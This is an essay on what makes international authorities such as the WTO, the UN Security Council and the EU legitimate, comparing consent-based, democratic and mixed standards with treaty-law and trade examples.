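# Legitimacy standards for global governance institutions

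## What it means for an international authority to be legitimate

In political theory, legitimacy is the right to rule. Philosophers have long asked what gives a king or a parliament that right. Since the 1990s, a growing literature has addressed the same question about bodies above or between states, usually called global governance institutions, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund, the UN Security Council and the International Criminal Court. Like governments, these institutions issue rules and attach consequences to breaking them, but they leave most of the work of government to states and claim no monopoly of force over a territory. A standard of legitimacy states the conditions such an institution must meet to have the right to rule.

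Questions about the legitimacy of international bodies are newer than many of the bodies themselves. As Bernstein (2011) points out in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, not long ago people took shared rule in international affairs to mean agreement among the great powers. Since then, governments have pooled authority or handed it to international bodies and private regulators, and the people affected have begun to expect social justice and environmental protection from those bodies as well as from their own governments.

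### The right to rule and the belief in it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006), now a standard treatment, distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy." An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, whether or not people believe it does. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe it has that right. The sociological meaning goes back to Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought people may believe in an order because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its laws. This explains why people obey, but not whether they ought to.

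The WTO shows how the two can differ. Its 166 members take their trade disputes to its panels. Until 2019, a government that lost before a panel could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That year the United States blocked new appointments to the body on the ground that it had overstepped its mandate. On 25 September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new members for the hundredth time, according to McLoone's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (2026). A losing government can still file an appeal, but the body no longer sits, so the ruling against that government never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void, and a WTO official put the number so far at 25, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

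Most members have nonetheless kept using the system. They had brought 55 new cases by October 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). A group of members set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020. With Cambodia's entry, it has 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

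All this is some evidence of sociological legitimacy, though not conclusive, since a government may bring a case because it expects to win, whatever it thinks of the court. It also does not answer the American complaint that the judges exceeded the authority members gave them. The Appellate Body's right to make those rulings depends on whether that complaint is correct, not on whether the United States or other governments accepted its authority. Buchanan and Keohane make the same point about the WTO as a whole, noting that people who argue over its legitimacy are arguing about whether it has the right to rule, and seldom about what others believe.

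Belief in an institution's legitimacy still has large practical effects. Dellmuth and colleagues (2022) argue in *Legitimacy in Global Governance* that a body such as the WTO can more easily attract members and money, and get its rules obeyed, when people think it legitimate, and that its members opt out or break the rules when that belief is lacking. They also measured these beliefs in surveys. One powerful member's refusal to cooperate has been enough to stop the WTO's Appellate Body from working, whoever is right about its mandate.

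People's beliefs may also affect whether an institution has the right to rule. Keohane's lecture *Governance and Legitimacy* (2007) argued that less democratic institutions that fit local beliefs can be normatively better than more democratic ones that do not, because people will coordinate around institutions that fit their beliefs and get the benefits. The political theorist David Beetham holds that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of those in it, and that their simply believing in it is not enough. Neither argument equates having the right to rule with being believed to have it. Keohane judges institutions by whether they give people better chances of leading their own lives, and treats belief as one input into that judgement.

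### What the right to rule includes

Buchanan and Keohane are right that an institution's legitimacy has two parts. The people who run the institution must be morally justified in making rules and in trying to secure compliance by penalizing those who break the rules or rewarding those who follow them. The people subject to the rules must have content-independent reasons to follow them, or at least not to interfere when others do.

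A content-independent reason is a reason to follow a rule because of who made it, whatever one thinks of the rule itself. In Buchanan and Keohane's example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow its rule about guests even if they think it silly. Likewise, a government that loses a trade case and thinks the panel misread the treaty has a content-independent reason to comply if the panel had the authority to decide. A government that complies only when it agrees with the ruling is treating the panel as an adviser. Bernstein, drawing on the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, writes that subjects of an authority substitute its decisions for their own evaluation. He adds that where states or firms decide anew each time whether to support an institution, there is no authority in any meaningful sense.

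Buchanan and Keohane ask only that these reasons be moral ones, which other reasons may outweigh. Writers on the state have usually assumed more, namely that citizens have a moral obligation to obey every law, that the state may coerce them to obey, and that it may keep rivals out of its territory by force. Buchanan and Keohane think this is far too strong for international bodies, which mostly have no coercive power and do not claim such extensive authority.

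The weaker notion, on which legitimacy gives people a reason not to interfere with an institution, also holds up better against an anarchist objection. Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that an autonomous person cannot be under a general obligation to do what someone else commands regardless of what the command is, and that all states are therefore illegitimate. Several philosophers have replied by loosening the link between a right to rule and a duty to obey. William Edmundson holds that legitimacy justifies a state in issuing directives, and that a duty to obey them arises only if further conditions hold. Arthur Applbaum holds that a legitimate authority has the power to change the legal or moral position of its subjects, who are liable to that power without necessarily being obliged to obey. A reason not to interfere is close to what remains of legitimacy on both accounts, and Wolff's argument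 does little against it, since a person can judge every WTO ruling on its merits and still think it wrong to wreck the system. But this reply is adequate only while the institution demands little of people. If it can freeze a person's bank account, that person will want to know more than why he should not interfere.

### Justice, legality and usefulness

A body can have the right to rule and still make unjust rules. Suppose a health campaigner thinks that WTO rules on drug patents are unjust because they keep essential medicines from poor patients. She can still accept that the WTO is entitled to make trade rules, in which case she has reason to campaign to change the patent rules rather than abolish the organisation. Buchanan and Keohane give two arguments for making the standard of legitimacy less demanding than justice. First, people disagree so much about what justice requires that hardly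 any institution could gather support if only just ones counted as legitimate. Second, even if everyone agreed, refusing to support every unjust institution would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs institutions that work. Legitimacy is still a minimum standard, and extremely unjust institutions fail to meet it.

Legitimate institutions can be unjust, but philosophers disagree about whether just ones can be illegitimate. John Rawls thought that just institutions are necessarily legitimate. Philip Pettit thinks that a state that imposes a social order in an inappropriate way is illegitimate however just the order is. Anyone who thinks a good enough ruler needs no permission has to side with Rawls, but his idea of justice includes a good deal of political equality, so it leaves less room for such a ruler than it may seem to.

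An institution is legal if it was set up, and acts, according to law. In the early 2000s, a committee of the Security Council put people suspected of links to terrorism on sanctions lists. States then had to freeze their assets, and the people listed got no hearing. The Council was using powers that states had granted it by treaty, so on most readings the lists were lawful. Someone listed by mistake could accept this and still deny that the Council had any right to treat them that way. Some lawyers equate legality with legitimacy, and hold that an institution is legitimate simply because states created it by the recognised procedures. But that is a substantive theory of what makes an institution legitimate, so they need to argue for it.

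Usefulness is the easiest of the three to confuse with legitimacy, since an institution that did nobody any good would have little claim on anyone. But a treaty could cut air pollution for every country in a region while putting nearly all the cost on the poorest of them. Every country would be better off, yet the poorest could still reasonably ask what entitles the others to set those terms. The rule of the road raises no such question, because it hardly matters which side people drive on as long as they all use the same one. Buchanan and Keohane use the driving rule to show that legitimacy begins to matter when everyone wants some institution but their interests and moral views lead them to prefer different ones. A. John Simmons, a follower of Locke, separates usefulness from legitimacy more sharply. He argues that showing it is better to have a state than not justifies having states, but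 that only a person's actual consent can give a particular state the right to command them.

### Why the question is harder above the state

Inside a democracy, people who disagree about what the law should be can vote, and the losers have at least had an equal say. There is no world electorate to settle disagreements between states this way. Buchanan and Keohane go further and say that there is no global public, meaning a worldwide community whose members agree on which matters are theirs to decide together and regularly discuss them. The WTO again shows the consequences. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. Since 1998 they had agreed to charge no customs duties on software, films and other electronic transmissions, but that agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026 because they could not reach consensus on extending it. By May, 60 members had made their own arrangement.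 Ambassadors in Geneva are now discussing whether to change the consensus rule or work around it, and the target for some kind of outcome is a ministerial conference in 2028, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

States also differ greatly in power. One vote per government gives a citizen of a very small country thousands of times the weight of a citizen of India, while weighting votes by population or wealth lets large countries dominate small ones. Formal equality can also mislead. A weak state that joins the WTO does so freely on paper, but staying out would seriously harm it.

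Most global governance institutions have no force of their own. The WTO, for example, cannot make a government change its tariffs; it can only allow the winner of a case to retaliate with tariffs of its own. Bernstein, following the political scientist Ian Hurd, argues that legitimacy matters so much in global governance because the other two ways of getting people to follow rules, coercion and inducements, are scarce there or cost too much. Keohane noticed that an institution depends most on people's belief in its right to rule where penalties are unlikely, which is also where one would expect that belief to be weakest.

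Some philosophers, known as political nationalists, hold that only states need legitimacy, because only states coerce people or hold political authority in a way that requires justification. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel answer that rules directly affecting the freedom of individuals, firms and states are now made in global settings that states created but no longer effectively control. Their answer is stronger for some international bodies than for others, because these bodies claim very different amounts of authority.

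### How much authority international bodies claim

Technical standard-setters exercise a modest form of authority. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes, publishes standard dimensions for freight containers, for example. Nobody has to follow an ISO standard, but containers of another size will not fit the cranes and ships, so the standard works much like a rule about which side of the road to drive on. Private standard-setting is not always such a simple matter of coordination. Bernstein found that organisations certifying sustainably managed forests and fisheries, or coffee and cocoa, face much stricter demands for democratic procedure than intergovernmental bodies do, which is puzzling because the certifiers' scope is narrow.

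Under the UN Charter, the Security Council's decisions bind every member state, including those with no seat on it, and it can order sanctions or authorise war. Five of its fifteen members have permanent seats and a veto. It has no army and relies on states to carry out its decisions.

The European Union is regional, but it has more authority over its member states than any global institution. An EU regulation is law in every member country without a vote in the national parliaments, and national courts must set aside national laws that conflict with it. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that disobey. However, EU citizens elect a parliament, and a country can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

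An institution may be legitimate in a narrow field and have no right to act outside it. Bernstein separates legitimacy, which concerns whether the authority an institution claims is justified, from the scope of that authority. Being legitimate does not by itself entitle an institution to claim more authority. The complaint that nobody elected an institution is therefore weak against the committee on containers but serious against the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members can order sanctions on anyone in the world.

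### Five rival standards

Writers have proposed five main answers to what gives an international authority the right to rule. One is that states must have consented to it. A democratic view requires that the people under it have an equal say in its decisions, either directly or through elected governments. A third view grants the right to an institution that delivers benefits people could not otherwise get. A fourth requires that those subject to an authority be able to challenge its actions and get them changed, because otherwise they live at its mercy even when it treats them well. Buchanan and Keohane defend a mixed standard that combines several criteria, including respect for basic human rights, benefits that no available alternative would match, and adherence to the institution's own rules and goals.

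Artificial intelligence has revived the question because a state, a company, or a group of them might gain AI dominance, a lead in AI so large that its holder could impose rules that no one else could resist. Such a ruler would have the force that international bodies have always lacked, but it might rule without the consent of anyone under it. The five standards differ on whether it could also have the right to rule.

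## The view that states must consent

State consent is the simplest of the five standards. It holds that an international body has the right to rule if, and only if, states created it by agreement, which nearly always means a treaty. Buchanan and Keohane call this the International Legal Pedigree View and reject it. Governments still appeal to it when they tell a complaining neighbour "you signed the treaty", and that reply usually makes the complaint look weaker.

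### The case for consent

Suppose a country joins a fisheries treaty that lets a commission set yearly catch limits, and one year its government thinks the limit is far too low. The government still has a reason to comply, because it agreed to let the commission decide. This reason is content-independent, and the agreement supplies it without anyone having to show that the commission is wise or that voters chose its members. International law has a rule to the same effect. Under Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO 1980), every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

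Under Article 34 of the convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Twenty rich countries therefore cannot write a treaty that obliges a poor one to open its waters to their trawlers without its consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly and in writing. An amendment to a multilateral treaty does not normally bind a party that rejects it.

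Weak states need the protection of a consent requirement more than strong ones do. A strong state that dislikes a proposed rule can offer money or threaten to act alone, while a weak one may have nothing to bargain with except its refusal. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of all its members. This legal equality gives Tuvalu the same right as China to turn down a treaty, though refusing may still have consequences for Tuvalu. Supporters of the consent requirement can also appeal to self-determination. If the citizens of a democracy have settled how to run their fisheries, a foreign commission that overrules them without their government's agreement seems to take away a decision that belongs to them.

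Even the law of treaties does not rest wholly on consent. A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law, and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not agree to set it aside. A treaty to trade in slaves, for example, would be void even if both governments signed it freely. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, prepared the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) as the basis for the convention. Its commentary on them called the idea that states can contract out of any rule "increasingly difficult to sustain". Anyone who equates legitimacy with legality has to accept these limits on consent.

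### Agreement under threat

If an authority's right to rule comes from agreement, it matters how the authority got that agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has separate rules for threats against a negotiator and threats against a country. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing the state's representative. The International Law Commission meant this to cover a threat to injure a negotiator's family, or to ruin his career by exposing a private indiscretion. Its example was the 1939 treaty that made Bohemia and Moravia a German protectorate. The Germans used what the commission called "third-degree methods of pressure" on the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, and his foreign minister, while also making the gravest threats against their country.

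Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state procured it by threatening or using force against the country itself, in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. Until the League of Nations, international lawyers held that force did not affect a treaty's validity, so a peace treaty dictated to the losing side was as binding as any other. This fitted a legal order that let states settle their disputes by war. Governments then restricted war in the League's Covenant, renounced it in the Pact of Paris of 1928, and banned the threat or use of force in the Charter. The commission concluded that the law could no longer uphold treaties that states had extracted by breaking that ban. It did not apply the rule to the past, so treaties that victors imposed before the ban remain valid.

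The commission also chose to make such treaties void rather than voidable, which would have left them standing until the injured state cancelled them. The ban on force concerns every state, so the treaty's validity should not depend on what the victim does. A victim that later regains its freedom may also want to keep some of the terms. If the treaty is void from the start, the victim can decide this as the legal equal of the state that attacked it, and anything it keeps is in effect a new treaty. The rules on fraud and bribery are milder. Under Article 45, a state that discovers a fraud and then carries on as though the treaty were valid can lose its right to object. A state that signed under the threat or use of force never loses that right, so years of compliance do not make the treaty valid.

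Some jurists told the commission that the rule would be useless, because the threat that got the treaty signed would also get it carried out. The commission replied that the United Nations provided a framework in which the rule could work. This was optimistic even in 1966, since any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself. But even when nobody can enforce the rule, it leaves the stronger state without a valid agreement to show others.

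The law on economic pressure is unclear. Several members of the commission wanted the article to cover a threat "to strangle the economy of a country". The majority kept the Charter's phrase, "threat or use of force", and left its exact scope to later interpretation. Newly independent states had reason to care. Sierra Leone's delegate complained that one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements had long bound former colonies and still bound some, in remarks reproduced by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments.

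The United Nations Conference on the Law of Treaties, which adopted the convention, settled on a compromise. In its *Declaration on the Prohibition of Military, Political or Economic Coercion in the Conclusion of Treaties*, it condemned the use of such pressure to make a state conclude a treaty. But the conference put the declaration in its Final Act, outside the convention, and nothing in the declaration makes such a treaty void. When Syria joined the convention, it announced that it read "force" in Article 52 as including economic, political and psychological coercion. The United Kingdom replied that this did not reflect what the conference had decided, and Sweden replied that the article should follow practice under the Charter. A government that signs because it would otherwise lose its export markets is therefore probably bound.

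Rich countries had an obvious interest in this outcome, but there is also a respectable case for it. Almost any bargain between unequal states involves some economic pressure, and if such pressure were enough to void a treaty, a weak state could escape any treaty it came to regret. Other states would then have less reason to make agreements with it. A narrower rule might have distinguished refusing a country a new benefit from threatening to take away one it already relies on, but the conference did not adopt such a rule.

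Aggressors are an exception. Article 52 concerns only force that violates the Charter, so it does not void terms that states impose on a defeated aggressor after a lawful war of defence. Article 75 adds that the convention leaves intact any treaty obligation that falls on an aggressor because of measures taken under the Charter, even if the aggressor did not consent. Members of the commission worried that a state might call its neighbour an aggressor to get rid of inconvenient treaties, so the exception covers only measures that conform to the Charter. They also did not want an aggressor to lose the protection of treaty law altogether, because that would make it harder to restore normal relations. The exception is a problem for the view that only consent can bind a state, since the aggressor has to disarm because of what it did, and its agreement has little to do with it.

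### Governments that have no right to consent

Many governments came to power without a fair election and systematically violate their citizens' human rights. Buchanan and Keohane argue that such a government cannot make an international body legitimate by consenting to it, because the government is not legitimate itself. Under treaty law, however, a dictator's signature binds a state as much as an elected president's does, and the treaty still binds the state under later governments. If the dictator broke the country's constitution by signing, the state can use Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to invalidate its consent only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

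Even if not every state is entitled to give or withhold consent, a defender of the view can argue that treating them all as if they were helps stop strong states from exploiting weak ones. Buchanan and Keohane answer that anyone who takes human rights seriously must reject this fiction. The defender can instead propose, for the sake of people everywhere, that an institution is legitimate only if all states consent to it. Buchanan and Keohane reply that this gives tyrannies a veto over legitimacy. They add that weak states are the majority in most multilateral bodies, and have more to fear from powerful states acting outside those bodies than inside them.

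The point about the veto is correct, but it applies only to the demand that every state consent before a body has any right to rule. Under the much weaker rule in Article 34, a dictator who refuses to join the fisheries commission keeps his own country out and leaves the other members free to govern themselves. The objection about transfer is harder to answer because it applies to dictators who do join. Their citizens have to live under the commission's rules because someone with no right to speak for them accepted those rules.

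### The Uruguay Round

Democratic governments may also have little choice about whether to sign. Buchanan and Keohane point out that consent can confer legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and a weak democracy's decision to join the WTO hardly is. They cite the law professor Richard Steinberg's account of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO.

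Before then, world trade ran on a 1947 treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and a developing country could belong to it without accepting strict rules on, for example, patents. By Steinberg's account, American negotiators in 1990 devised a plan some of them called "the power play", and the European Community agreed to back it. They would combine the new rules on services, intellectual property and investment with the rules on trade in goods in a single package, which each country had to accept or reject as a whole. The United States and the Community would then join the new organisation and leave the old GATT, so a country that rejected the package would lose guaranteed access to the world's two biggest markets.

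In law the developing countries consented. No one threatened force, and a party to the GATT was entitled to withdraw from it. But the United States and the Community made refusing worse by arranging to withdraw access that poorer countries already had, in order to get their signatures. Those countries were therefore in a different position from a worker who takes the only job in town and is still bound by the contract, because that worker's employer did not eliminate the other jobs. This makes the countries' consent a poor basis for saying that the WTO has a right to rule them, even if it is good enough to make the treaty binding.

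A formal right to refuse also does little for a country acting alone. The WTO gives each member one vote and works by consensus, but *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) describes a process open to economic power, in which developing countries mostly have to act in coalitions even though they make up three-quarters of the membership. Some of them have little or no voice otherwise. Together they have been able to refuse a lot. Steinberg's *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (2009) found that the WTO had not produced one ambitious new trade agreement since 1995, partly because developing countries often spoke as a bloc. The need for agreement has therefore protected them from new terms since the Uruguay Round ended, but it also lets any member that benefits from the 1994 rules refuse to change them.

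### Drift and holdouts

States consent to an institution at a particular time, but the institution goes on acting for decades. The governments that signed the UN Charter in 1945 did not have the Security Council's later sanctions lists in mind. Officials have to use their judgement, and Buchanan and Keohane argue that voters' influence becomes merely nominal somewhere along the chain from voter to parliament to minister to international official. This already happens within states, and an international body makes the chain longer.

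Treaty law allows for some drift from what states first agreed to, mostly in the institution's favour. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must consider how the parties have since applied a treaty, if that practice shows they agree on its meaning. A state's silence may count as agreement. Under Article 56, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause. A state may cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations.

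Requiring consent also creates a problem with holdouts, because a state can refuse to consent at all. If fifty countries ban a chemical that destroys the ozone layer and one refuses, the factories can move there, and that country still benefits from the restored ozone layer. On a strict consent view, the others have no grounds for complaint against it. Governments have sometimes agreed in advance to be bound by decisions they may oppose. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, a majority can tighten some controls for every member. But those controls do not bind a state that never joined, and an AI treaty would have the same gap if one leading developer state refused to sign.

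### Better kinds of consent

Buchanan and Keohane keep a role for consent but count only the consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. They strongly presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of these states, though not every one of them has to agree. Switzerland's absence from the UN until 2002 did not make the UN illegitimate, and opposition from a democracy fighting an unjust war would not count against an institution set up to prevent such wars.

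Counting only the consent of democracies that respect rights excludes dictators, but it also excludes the people they rule. Those people have no government that can consent for them, and the institution will answer mainly to the citizens of democracies, who tend to be richer. Buchanan and Keohane recognize this problem and so treat democratic consent as insufficient. Someone must also decide which states qualify as democracies that respect rights, and if the qualifying states decide this themselves, they have an interest in keeping the list short.

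Ongoing consent is meant to deal with institutions that gradually exceed their powers. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might have to reaffirm an institution's founding treaty periodically, so that a government can object to what it sees as overreach before it consents again. But each renewal also lets the members that would lose least by leaving demand concessions. The United States could win concessions for renewing the WTO agreement that Ghana could not, and members might end up repeating the bargaining of the Uruguay Round every ten years.

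*Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz 2016) describes a more demanding proposal by the philosopher Thomas Christiano, which he calls a fair democratic association. In it, states that represent their citizens democratically make agreements under free and fair conditions, and any state may refuse. Christiano argues that people's judgements about justice are biased towards their own interests, so they need a way to correct one another's biases, and each person needs to be able to see that the others treat him as an equal. This requires democracy within a country, where people share a whole legal order, but fair agreement among representative governments is enough between countries, where cooperation is mostly optional. The WTO fails this test because the Uruguay Round was not negotiated on fair terms. Christiano grants that people may often have reason to go along with what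 such institutions decide, but he denies that they have a reason to do so when they disagree.

Lefkowitz accepts much of this but thinks Christiano is wrong about why it works. Christiano says that an association of states copes well with unequal stakes because states with more to gain or lose will put more effort into negotiating. Lefkowitz replies that what matters is who has the authority to make the rules, and that the association's real advantage is that states may refuse to join or hold out for better terms. They have this freedom because, for the most part, they can treat one another justly while sharing only a few basic rules, including bans on aggressive war and on intervention in other states, and rules on who is responsible for pollution that crosses borders. These rules bind every state, whereas joining a common market is optional. This is a good answer to a state that holds out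 over the ozone layer, since it has no right to refuse. But it does not settle how large a cut each country must make, which is usually what states disagree about.

He also doubts that fair agreement between democracies would treat every citizen as an equal. Most people know little about international law, and a government may present only the views of its domestic majority in negotiations.

Lefkowitz's main criticism is that Christiano "makes the perfect enemy of the good". He argues that an institution can have some legitimacy even if no one agreed to it under fair conditions, provided that the people under its rules would treat others more justly by deferring to it than by relying on their own judgement. He thinks this standard is not hard to meet in international affairs, because national politicians know little about foreigners and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens.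 He relies on the safeguards that Buchanan and Keohane propose, such as respect for basic human rights and officials whom outsiders can hold to account, as evidence that an institution is making an honest effort to be fair.

This is a strong argument for rules that bar governments from harming people abroad, such as a ban on dumping toxic waste in a neighbour's river. It is weaker for the terms of the Uruguay Round, such as the WTO's rules on drug patents. A poor country that objects to those rules may well be biased, but so were the negotiators who wrote them, and the negotiators had more power. Honest officials can correct for bias in how they apply a rule, but they have no authority to rewrite the agreement that produced it.

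## The view that authority must be democratic, and the democratic deficit

Citizens usually have no vote on what an international body does after their government joins it, even if they elected that government fairly and it joined freely. On the democratic view, this is a defect in the body's right to rule, because people subject to power should share control of it as equals, whoever holds it. A Senegalese fisherman can vote against a government that halves his catch, and on this view he should not lose that protection when a commission in another country halves it instead.

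### Cosmopolitan democracy

In the early 1990s the political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi turned this view into a programme they called cosmopolitan democracy. The Cold War had just ended and many countries were becoming democracies, but national parliaments were losing control over trade, finance and pollution. Held and Archibugi wanted people to have a say in regional and global bodies as well as in their own countries, for example through a directly elected world assembly.

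Immanuel Kant thought reason demanded a world republic, but he settled for a voluntary association of states, arguably in part because he feared a "soulless despotism". Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, defends a world state. It would have taxes, elections and means of coercion, but it would share power with national governments. It would admit any population that wanted to join and chose its representatives freely.

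The view starts from the moral claim that every human being counts equally, and for everyone, not just for compatriots. Held and Maffettone, in *Moral Cosmopolitanism and Democratic Values*, think that nearly everyone who writes about global politics now accepts this claim. They add that it fits well with democracy but does not entail it. Someone can believe that a Bolivian child matters as much as a Swiss one and still want doctors, rather than voters, to decide who gets a scarce vaccine first. To get from moral equality to democracy, some democrats argue that democracy produces the best decisions, others argue that people owe one another an equal say whatever the results, and others combine the two arguments.

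Held and Maffettone describe three forms that global democracy could take. It could be an association of democratic states, which is close to what Christiano proposes. It could give people a say in each body whose decisions affect them. Or it could give every human being an equal say in every global body, as a member of one world people. Held and Maffettone use this last and most demanding form as their test case.

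Buchanan and Keohane object that the democratic standard was made for states and fits poorly with bodies that lack a state's powers. Held and Maffettone partly agree, but reply that majority rule and political parties are only one way to realise democratic values such as political equality, accountability and public debate. A committee on container sizes, for example, can publish its reasons and consult the ports without holding elections.

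Judging global institutions by whether they publish their reasons and hold hearings makes the democratic standard easier to apply, but it may also make it too easy to meet. A well-run dictatorship could do both. People in a democracy can also remove those who govern them, so a standard that drops this power needs a substitute, such as the popular control that the philosopher Philip Pettit proposes.

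### The dispute over the European Union

The European Union is the best test of these arguments, because its citizens directly elect the European Parliament, which helps make binding law. National governments nominate the members of the European Commission, which proposes the laws. The Parliament and the Council of Ministers, made up of ministers from each country, then amend and pass them. Since the late 1970s critics have complained of a "democratic deficit", meaning that the Union has more power than its citizens can control.

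Follesdal and Hix, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, set out the complaint as it stood around 2005. Ministers negotiating in Brussels escape scrutiny by their national parliaments, and the European Parliament was too weak to make up for this. Voters use European elections to reward or punish their national governments, so they never choose between rival plans for Europe. The institutions are also so unlike national ones that few people can understand them. The Union can therefore adopt policies that majorities in many member countries oppose. Social democrats add that these policies favour markets over welfare, partly because companies organise more easily in Brussels than consumers or trade unions do.

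The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone thinks that this complaint mistakes what kind of body the Union is, and that its problem is credibility rather than democracy. He sees the Union as a regulator, like a national telecoms agency or central bank but larger. Its job is to correct market failures, which should make some people better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement). He thinks a parliamentary majority that controlled the regulator would use it to benefit its own supporters at others' expense, and that people would then stop trusting the regulator. Majone therefore wants more open decisions, stronger review by courts and better experts, with party politics kept out.

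Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the ‘Democratic Deficit’*, bases his case on the Union's limited powers and on governments' control over it. At the time it could raise no more than about 1.3 per cent of its members' GDP, had no police or army, and employed fewer people than a modest European city. An ordinary law needed at least 74 per cent of the weighted votes in the Council, and a treaty change needed every government's consent. The officials and ministers in the Council act on instructions from governments that voters can remove.

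Moravcsik also argues that the Union specialises in work that democracies already keep away from elections at home, such as central banking, constitutional cases and trade diplomacy. They do so because most citizens have no time to become experts, courts have to protect minorities from majorities, and small groups with a lot at stake can capture ordinary politics. For example, a protected industry will lobby hard for a tariff that costs each consumer a few euros a year, which consumers will hardly notice. An insulated trade official can serve those consumers better than their own parliament does, which is why Moravcsik suggests that the Union may be "more 'representative' precisely because it is, in a narrow sense, less 'democratic'". On low turnout, he notes that west European voters cared most about health care, education, crime, pensions and tax, none of which was mainly the Union's responsibility.

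Follesdal and Hix accept much of this. They would keep courts and food safety agencies independent, and they accept that the Union's policies may be fairly close to the centre of European opinion. But they deny that most of those policies make nobody worse off. Opening a market hurts firms that used to sell only at home, and farm subsidies take money from taxpayers and give it to farmers. When a policy creates winners and losers, Majone's argument does not justify keeping the decision from voters.

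Follesdal and Hix's main argument would hold even if the Union's policies matched what most Europeans want today. A benevolent king can also give people what they want, but nothing ensures that he or his successor will keep doing so. People also work out what they want partly by hearing rival parties argue, so if parties never compete over European policy, nobody can know what Europeans would choose after such an argument. Follesdal and Hix apply this to Moravcsik's point about apathy too, arguing that voters may ignore the Union's business because no party has told them what they stand to gain or lose from it. A voter who dislikes the Commission's farm policy cannot vote for a rival team with a different one. The available opposition often wants to leave or dismantle the Union, so dislike of a policy turns into dislike of the whole system.

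Moravcsik is right that critics often hold the Union to a standard that no country meets. But his comparison with domestic agencies leaves out an important difference in how easily their mandates can be changed. A national parliament that dislikes what its central bank does can usually change the law that governs the bank. The European Central Bank's mandate is in a treaty that governments can change only unanimously, so a large majority of Europeans could want a different mandate for decades without getting one. The high thresholds that Moravcsik counts as protection against a superstate also make it hard for voters to change past decisions.

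His other premises have weakened since 2002. In 2020 the member governments agreed to borrow up to €750 billion jointly for pandemic recovery, which is hard to describe as minor regulation, although every member state had to approve it. Control through national governments is also only as democratic as those governments are. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary had become an "electoral autocracy", but Hungary's ministers continued to vote in the Council on laws that apply across the EU.

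Turnout in European Parliament elections fell at every election from 1979 to 2014, from about 62 per cent to about 43 per cent, even though the Parliament gained a great deal of power over those years. This fits Moravcsik's claim that giving people more chances to take part does not make them interested. Turnout rose to nearly 51 per cent in 2019 and stayed there in 2024. By 2019, Brexit and the euro and refugee crises had made European policy a subject of everyday argument, so the rise gives Follesdal and Hix some support, though national elections in EU countries still draw about 68 per cent on average.

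They had also proposed a remedy, an open contest for the presidency of the Commission, and the Union has since tried a version of it. In 2014 the main party groups in the Parliament each named a candidate before the election, and Jean-Claude Juncker, the candidate of the largest group, became president. In 2019 the governments passed over the parties' candidates and nominated Ursula von der Leyen, who had not run. She was her party's candidate in 2024 and kept the post. The contests have done little to turn European elections into a choice of government. German polls before the 2014 election showed that the Social Democrats' candidate, Martin Schulz, was more popular than Juncker, yet Germans planned to vote for much the same parties as in a national election. But this was a weak test of the idea, since voters had little reason to base their vote on a candidate whom the governments could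 reject afterwards.

### Dahl's doubt

The EU covers one continent, and a country must be a democracy to join. The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that democracy could work among states at all. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) he concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy".

Dahl began with democracies themselves, where citizens find it notoriously difficult to control their government's main decisions on foreign affairs, even though they elect that government, share a language with many of its critics and can read about its failures in the newspapers. He saw no reason to expect that citizens of many different countries could gain as much control over an international system. Size also involves a trade-off, which he had studied earlier with Edward Tufte. Each citizen has more influence in a small political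 unit than in a large one, but only the large one can handle problems such as acid rain. The more varied a population is, the harder it also becomes to say what would be good for all of it.

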